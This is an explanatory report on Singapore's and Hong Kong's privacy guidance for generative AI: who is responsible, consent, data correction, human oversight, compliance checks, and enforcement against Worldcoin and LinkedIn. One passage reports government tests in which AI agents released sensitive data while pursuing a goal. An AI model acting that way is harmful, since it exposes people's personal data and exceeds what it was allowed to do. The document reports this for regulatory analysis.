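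BSA wanted the commission to give more examples of when generative AI developers can use such exceptions. It argued that consent is unworkable in some cases, such as training a system to detect cyberattacks from network logs that happen to contain personal data. It also objected to the draft treating training as a purpose in itself, because a model that drafts templates carries much less risk than one that gives medical advice. BSA has a point about risk, but people whose letters or calls end up in a training set may care whatever the model is for.

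### Who is responsible once a system is running

The commission divides the companies behind a generative AI system into three groups. After the consultation, it confirmed that a company can belong to more than one group.

- **Model providers** develop models and make them available. They have all the PDPA's duties when they train on personal data, including prompts they collect from other companies' systems. If they keep identifiable training data for future models, the commission encourages them to publish their reasons and review regularly whether they still need it.
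- **System providers** build products around models. When they handle data for a client, they are data intermediaries. The commission expects them to review periodically whether new kinds of system need more security.
- **System deployers** use the systems or let others use them. They have primary responsibility for making sure that the systems they choose can comply with the PDPA.

Before pasting in a customer's letter, the travel agency, as a deployer, should decide what it wants the chatbot to do and how much of the letter that requires. It should also tell its staff what they may enter. If the chatbot company uses the letter only to produce a reply for the agency, the company is a data intermediary. If it also trains on the letter, it takes on all the PDPA's duties and needs a basis for that use, such as the customer's consent after an AI-specific notification.

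The agency does not need to give such a notice just to draft a reply. The commission considers these notices most important for training and fine-tuning, but supports companies that choose to give them in other situations. ASIFMA and ACT had opposed extending the requirement to everyday use.

A small agency may struggle to assess a large company's model. Deployers must ensure they have enough information about a provider's safeguards, but the commission only encourages providers to share it. ACT thought the guidelines could help small businesses most by improving disclosure by providers. It suggested a short document covering matters such as training data, retention and measured rates of data leakage. BSA preferred standard datasheets and contract terms over separate disclosures for each customer. A standard document would probably satisfy both groups.

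The commission also tells deployers to review their safeguards regularly, especially for AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps with little human involvement. At the Singapore Data Festival, where the commission launched the guidelines, an IMDA director described tests with South Korean partners in which agents accidentally released sensitive data while pursuing a goal.

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore argued at the same event that live data will disrupt AI governance more than fixed training datasets will. He also warned that consent works less well when AI systems infer far more than people agreed to share. His criticism applies to the AI-specific notification, which tells people what data a company will train on but not necessarily what the finished system may infer about them.

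### Requests to see or correct data in a trained model

The PDPA gives people a right to see and correct their personal data, even after a developer has used it for training. A company can refuse access if the burden would be unreasonable, or refuse a correction if it has reasonable grounds.

These requests are hard to carry out in generative AI. Training datasets are enormous, and a trained model does not keep the text in an ordinary database that someone can search and edit. BSA pointed out that some developers also delete their training data to protect privacy, so they have nothing to look up. The commission recognises such difficulties but does not accept them as a general excuse.

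The commission expects companies to check data for accuracy when they collect it, record where it came from and consider each request individually. Correcting a document that a chatbot looks up when it answers is relatively easy. For data inside the model itself, companies should follow emerging techniques for removing it and adopt suitable ones as they mature. The commission also encourages them to delete personal data from training datasets before the next training run.

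In the meantime, companies can use output filters, which stop a chatbot from giving certain answers. ASIFMA and ACT both asked the commission to accept such fixes where deletion is not feasible. Filters are a sensible stopgap because retraining a large model for every deletion request would be extremely expensive. But the data stays in the model, and an unusual question may get past the filter.

If the man discovers that the chatbot repeats his relative's post, and the post names the wrong illness, he can ask the developer for a correction. The developer might filter the answer now and remove the post before training its next model. If the post is accurate, the man can still ask to see the data, but he can't use the right to correction to have a true statement about his health removed.

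### The guidelines' legal force

The 2024 guidelines do not bind companies or the commission, and the PDPA prevails if the guidelines conflict with it. The 2026 guidelines are also advisory, but they interpret binding duties, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. Rajah & Tann expect them to be important when the commission decides whether a company has broken the PDPA.

The consequences of ignoring the commission's guidance depend on which part a company ignores. A developer does not break the law merely by keeping no record of where its training data came from. One that trains on customers' data after giving only a vague notice may lack valid consent and so risk a financial penalty under the PDPA, though it could argue that the Act requires less than the commission thinks.

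### Other measures at the Singapore Data Festival

On the same day, IMDA published separate, voluntary guidelines that ask companies offering chatbots to the public to publish an information card. The card should explain in plain language what the chatbot is for, how it handles users' data and how to report problems. Teo compared it to a medicine label. Chng (2026) reports in *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* that Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology company Synapxe committed to introducing cards within 12 months.

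The commission also released a guide to federated learning, in which organisations train a model together by sharing only updates to the model, not their original data. Hospitals, for example, could use it to develop a diagnostic tool without giving one another their patients' records. The commission updated its guide to synthetic data, artificial data that developers can use in place of real records.

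Denise Wong and Satoru Tezuka, the heads of the Singapore and Japanese commissions, signed a memorandum of cooperation at the festival. DPEX Network describes it as the first between the two regulators. To reduce companies' compliance costs, they agreed to develop model contract clauses for sending personal data between the two countries and to promote an international certification system for such transfers.

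## Hong Kong: Ada Chung's framework for organisations that buy and use AI

On 11 June 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, Ada Chung, published *Artificial Intelligence: Model Personal Data Protection Framework* (PCPD, 2024), a voluntary framework for organisations that buy AI systems and use them with personal data. It covers generative AI as well as systems that make predictions, such as credit scores.

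### Why the framework addresses deployers

Chung's office had already published guidance on ethical AI in August 2021. Slaughter and May's *HK Data Privacy Commissioner's New Model Framework* (2024) describes developers and vendors as the main audience for that guidance. By 2024 the office had noticed that more organisations, especially small and medium-sized businesses, were buying AI systems because large models were too expensive and slow for many to build. This divided responsibility between supplier and customer. A travel agency that subscribes to a chatbot does not train the model, but it chooses the product and decides which letters its staff paste into it. The office still refers organisations that build their own models to the 2021 guidance.

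Both documents promote the same three "data stewardship values" (being respectful, beneficial and fair) and the same seven ethical principles: accountability; human oversight; transparency and interpretability; data privacy; fairness; beneficial AI; and reliability, robustness and security. Their four-part structures are also similar. Based on Chambers' list of the parts of the 2021 guidance, the main difference is in the third part, which dealt with developing models and now deals with customising bought ones.

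### Strategy, suppliers and the governance committee

The first part is mostly for senior managers. They should decide what the organisation will use AI for, which uses they will forbid, and how to keep an inventory of its systems. Before buying a system, they should settle several questions about the supplier:

- Which privacy, security and ethical requirements must the supplier meet, and which international standards should it follow?
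- Is the supplier competent, and will it help to monitor and maintain the system?
- Who controls the personal data, and do the parties need a data processing agreement?
- Will personal data leave Hong Kong?
- How will the organisation handle the system's output, for instance by labelling it or removing personal data?

An organisation that controls which personal data goes into a system is probably a data user and has all the duties the PDPO imposes on data users. A supplier that just provides the platform is probably a data processor, which the PDPO regulates only through its client.

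The office also recommends an AI governance committee that reports to the board. A senior executive should lead it, and its members should include technical, legal, business and customer service staff. The office accepts a "similar body" and wants organisations to apply its advice in proportion to the risk, which leaves room for a small travel agency that could hardly fill such a committee.

Staff who review a system's output need training and the authority to overrule it. The office warns that without these, human oversight may be "merely a gesture".

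### Matching human oversight to risk

The same model can be harmless in one job and risky in another. The office considers a generative AI tool for internal translation less risky than a chatbot that answers customers directly. A risk assessment should look at the amount, sensitivity, quality and security of the personal data, and at how likely and how severe any harm would be. The result determines how closely people should supervise the system:

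- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system makes decisions by itself. This suits minimal or low risks.
- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system and step in when necessary. This is for cases in between.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** people keep control of each decision. High-risk systems should work this way.

The office's examples include a system that assesses people's creditworthiness. A poor assessment can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, whereas a poorly chosen advertisement is unlikely to affect anyone much. The office therefore lists automated financial decisions based on such assessments among the uses that may carry higher risk. A bank that buys such a system should have an employee control the decision on each application.

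That employee has to understand the system's output well enough to reject it, and avoid trusting it too readily. The bank may need the supplier to explain the output. The need for an explanation also affects which model the bank should buy. A decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple tests, is easier to explain than a deep neural network but usually less accurate. The office suggests that a clear explanation may matter more than accuracy when a decision affects a customer's access to a service. The bank should record how it made this trade-off. As far as possible, it should also let applicants ask for an explanation or human intervention, and it should consider letting them opt out.

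A weakness of the office's advice is that it lets organisations consider the human-in-command approach if keeping a human in the loop is not "cost-effective or practicable". A bank with thousands of applications a day could use this to justify reducing supervision of a system that needs more of it.

### Customising, testing and managing the system

Many deployers adapt a bought model with their own data, by fine-tuning it or connecting it to documents it can search when answering. The office's example is a fashion retailer that wants a chatbot to recommend clothes. The retailer may need customers' past purchases and browsing histories, but not their names or contact details. It could also use anonymised or synthetic data, or choose a simpler model that needs less data. If the chatbot looks up someone's personal data to answer a question, the retailer should discard the data afterwards.

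Before launch, organisations should test the system for errors and bias, try malicious inputs and compare its decisions with human decisions. They should also tell staff what information they may enter. The office advises a law firm that uses a chatbot for drafting to warn employees against entering clients' personal or confidential information, taking into account whether the chatbot runs on the firm's own servers or in the cloud.

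Once the system is running, the organisation should keep records, audit the system regularly and reassess the risks after any significant change. It should also have an incident response plan with six elements: defining, monitoring for, reporting, containing, investigating and recovering from AI incidents. A designated person should be able to stop the system. The office advises telling regulators and the people affected as soon as practicable, although the PDPO does not yet require organisations to report breaches.

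### Communicating with those affected

Organisations should disclose that they use AI unless this is obvious, and explain its purpose, limitations and effects in plain language. The office also suggests publishing the results of risk assessments, except where this would reveal commercial secrets.

When a decision may significantly affect someone, a good explanation covers how much AI was involved, why the organisation needed the personal data and which factors mattered most. If an explanation is not feasible, the organisation should say so. A company that uses AI to detect fraud may keep its indicators secret so that customers cannot learn to evade detection.

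### Which duties are legally binding

Much of the advice on data restates the PDPO's six data protection principles, which bind an organisation whether or not it uses AI. An organisation that collects personal data must tell people what the data will be used for and what kinds of recipients it may be given to, which may include an AI supplier. If a supplier processes the data on its behalf, the organisation must use a contract or other means to ensure that the supplier protects the data and does not keep it too long.

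The rest is voluntary, including the committee, the risk assessment, the incident plan and the choice of human oversight. None of the PDPO's six principles expressly gives people a right to have a human review an AI decision or explain it. A bank could therefore ignore the most protective advice in the credit example and still comply with the PDPO, as long as it handled the applicant's data lawfully.

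### Chung's case for guidance and the link to Beijing

In May 2025, Chung saw no immediate need for a law on AI because she considered the existing privacy rules sufficient (Li, 2025, *Hong Kong sees no need for AI-specific legislation, regulator says*). An assistant commissioner from her office explained in a broadcast interview that the PDPO is technology-neutral, so it already applies when organisations use AI to process personal data (PCPD summary, June 2026).

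In GovInsider's *Proactive AI governance the mantra for HK's Privacy Commissioner*, Chung said people would support new technology if they were confident of keeping their privacy rights. She wants regulators to help innovation as well as police it. Her office organised its guidance around ordinary business processes so that companies would adopt it.

In the same interview she was more open to new rules. She expected regulation or guidance for sectors such as healthcare and education, and thought AI agents might need "an entirely new regulatory approach". The government has asked its Department of Justice to coordinate a review of the law. In June 2026 李 reported that the justice secretary, Paul Lam, was considering legislation against harmful uses such as deepfake fraud, and guidelines or public education for other areas.

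Chung's preface to the framework presents it as support for the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in 2023. She calls AI security a major field of national security and hopes the framework will also help the digital economy of the Greater Bay Area, which links Hong Kong and Macao with nearby mainland cities. In *Strong privacy safeguards are vital for safe AI use*, Chung (2026) later associated the initiative with giving AI's development and safety equal importance. That fits her preference for guidance, but the initiative's influence on the detailed advice is hard to see. The framework's footnotes mostly refer to international standards and to American and British guidance.

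### What the office found when it checked organisations

Chung's office checked 28 organisations between August 2023 and February 2024, before the framework existed (DataGuidance, *PCPD reports on privacy implications of AI after inspections of 28 organizations*). It then checked 60 organisations in 2025 and 60 in 2026, and asked whether they followed the framework. It published the results in *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2025) and a 2026 statement with almost the same title.

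| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations checked | 60 | 60 |
| Using AI | 48 (80%) | 57 (95%) |
| Using AI with personal data | 24 | 24 |
| Of those 24, with AI policies | 15 (63%) | 12 (50%) |
| Of those 24, mentioning AI in their notices when collecting data | 7 (29%) | 7 (29%) |
| Breaches of the PDPO found | None | None |

The fall in AI policies may not be a real decline, because it amounts to three organisations and the 2026 round included five new sectors. Ten more organisations planned to adopt such policies. In 2026, 17 of the 24 also had rules for employees' use of generative AI, and 19 kept a human in the loop. However, the share whose boards had discussed AI fell from 79 to 54 per cent.

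A finding of "no breach" may mean little, as the figures on notices show. All 24 organisations told people why they were collecting data, but 17 did not mention AI in those notices. The office counted this as compliant, even though its own framework recommends disclosing AI use clearly and prominently.

### Rules for employees

In a 2024 survey by Chung's office, nearly 70 per cent of enterprises recognised significant privacy risks in using AI, but only 28 per cent of those enterprises had an AI security policy (PCPD, 2025).

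On 31 March 2025 the office published a checklist to help organisations write rules for employees who use generative AI. The PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Publishes (1) Checklist on Guidelines* (2025) summarises what these rules should cover:

- which tools employees may use, and for what;
- what information they may enter, and how they may use and store the output;
- how they should check answers for mistakes and bias, and when to label them;
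- who may use the tools, on which devices, and how to report incidents;
- what happens to employees who break the rules.

The office opened a telephone hotline for organisations with questions about AI on the same day.

### Worldcoin and LinkedIn

Chung has been stricter in individual cases. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, gave free tokens to people who let it scan their faces and irises to prove that they were human. It scanned 8,302 people in Hong Kong and planned to keep their data for up to ten years to train the AI models it used for verification.

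In May 2024 Chung found that this was too long and that the scans were excessive, because staff at the scanners could see that the participants were human. She also found that Worldcoin had collected the data unfairly, partly because its privacy notice and consent form were not in Chinese. She ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to stop scanning people in the city. Investigators had made ten covert visits and entered six premises with warrants, according to the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Finds that the Operation of the Worldcoin Project* (2024). The case shows that the PDPO can limit how long a company keeps data for training, although it concerned verification models rather than generative AI.

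LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional social network, planned to train generative AI on its users' data. It had about 3.52 million users in Hong Kong and had opted them in by default, according to Lam's *LinkedIn users alert your data helps train AI models*. Chung's office wrote to the company about the default setting on 3 October 2024. LinkedIn stopped using Hong Kong users' data to train generative AI on 11 October, according to the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Welcomes LinkedIn's Pause* (2024).

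The pause lasted just over a year. After talks with the office that ended in April 2025, LinkedIn began training generative AI on Hong Kong users' profiles and public posts on 3 November 2025. It promised to comply with the PDPO and to let users keep control of their data. But users who objected still had to turn off a default setting, according to the PCPD's *LinkedIn Will Commence Using Users' Personal Data for Training Generative AI Models* (2025).

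This result is hard to reconcile with the PDPO if training is a new purpose, because the law then requires express consent, which a user who never opens the settings has not given. The office did not explain in its statement why the default was acceptable. Users got a year's delay and a public warning, but not the opt-in choice that the office's original concern implied.

### Deepfakes and AI agents

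In February 2026 Chung's office joined 60 other privacy authorities in a statement on AI-generated images. Users of an AI chatbot had reportedly made about 3 million sexualised images within 11 days, including some of real women and children. Writing the next month, Chung warned that making or sharing a deepfake may breach the PDPO if it uses personal data for a new purpose or uses data that was collected unfairly. A malicious deepfake may also count as doxxing, which carries much heavier penalties.

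The office has also warned about AI agents. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* describes the office's earlier statement on OpenClaw, an agent that can act autonomously with extensive access to a user's system. On 25 August 2026 the office supplemented the framework with guidance on agents. Its nine recommendations include restricting the information and systems an agent can reach for each task, telling people when agents process their data, and using human review to catch invented or inaccurate details. The office drew on a Chinese national security guideline for agents published the month before, so the mainland influence is more concrete here than in the 2024 framework.

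The guidance is not law, but Linklaters regards it as a sign of what the PCPD considers compliant. The PCPD's *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI* states that some of the recommendations also apply to individuals who use agents to process personal data.

### Developers outside Hong Kong

The framework leaves most of the work to the customer, who may know little about how a foreign developer trained its model. Organisations should consider where a supplier's training data came from and whether the supplier obtained it lawfully, but a small business can hardly make a large AI company disclose this. The law also places the burden on the customer. The law firm Tanner De Witt, in *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner claws back privacy protection from agentic AI tools*, expects the Privacy Commissioner's office to hold the organisation that uses an AI agent responsible, and most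 likely not its developer.

Chung says developers, too, have unavoidable responsibilities. The 2021 guidance addresses them, but it is also voluntary. Her office also relies on international cooperation. At the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of more than 130 privacy authorities, it co-sponsored a resolution on AI training data that called for closer cross-border enforcement. LinkedIn's pause shows that a foreign company may respond to a letter, but LinkedIn had millions of local accounts, and Worldcoin had premises in the city. A developer that scrapes the web from abroad may have neither, which would give the office less leverage over it.

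### The letter and the forum post in Hong Kong

Chung's framework is meant for organisations like the travel agency. Before staff paste a customer's letter into a chatbot, the agency should approve the chatbot, check the supplier's terms and tell staff to remove names and other details the chatbot does not need. An employee should read the chatbot's draft before sending it. The office would consider the risk higher if the agency let the chatbot answer customers directly.

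The agency probably does not need fresh consent under the PDPO to draft a reply, because doing so is closely enough related to arranging the trip. It must still have told the customer what kinds of companies may receive the data, and must take steps to make the supplier protect the data. Letting the supplier train a general model on the letter would probably be a new purpose, for which the agency would need the customer's express consent.

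The framework gives much less protection to the man whose relative posted about his illness. The developer that scraped the forum falls under the 2021 guidance. If the PDPO applies, the developer must also collect data fairly and not excessively, and the PDPO's six principles contain no equivalent of Singapore's exception for publicly available data. The limit on using data for new purposes is harder to apply, because the developer could argue that its purpose never changed. The relative posted to discuss an illness, but the developer collected the post for training from the start.

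If the chatbot puts the man's name and illness into a reply to the agency's customer, the employee who checks the draft should remove them. That would prevent one disclosure, but the information would remain in the developer's model.
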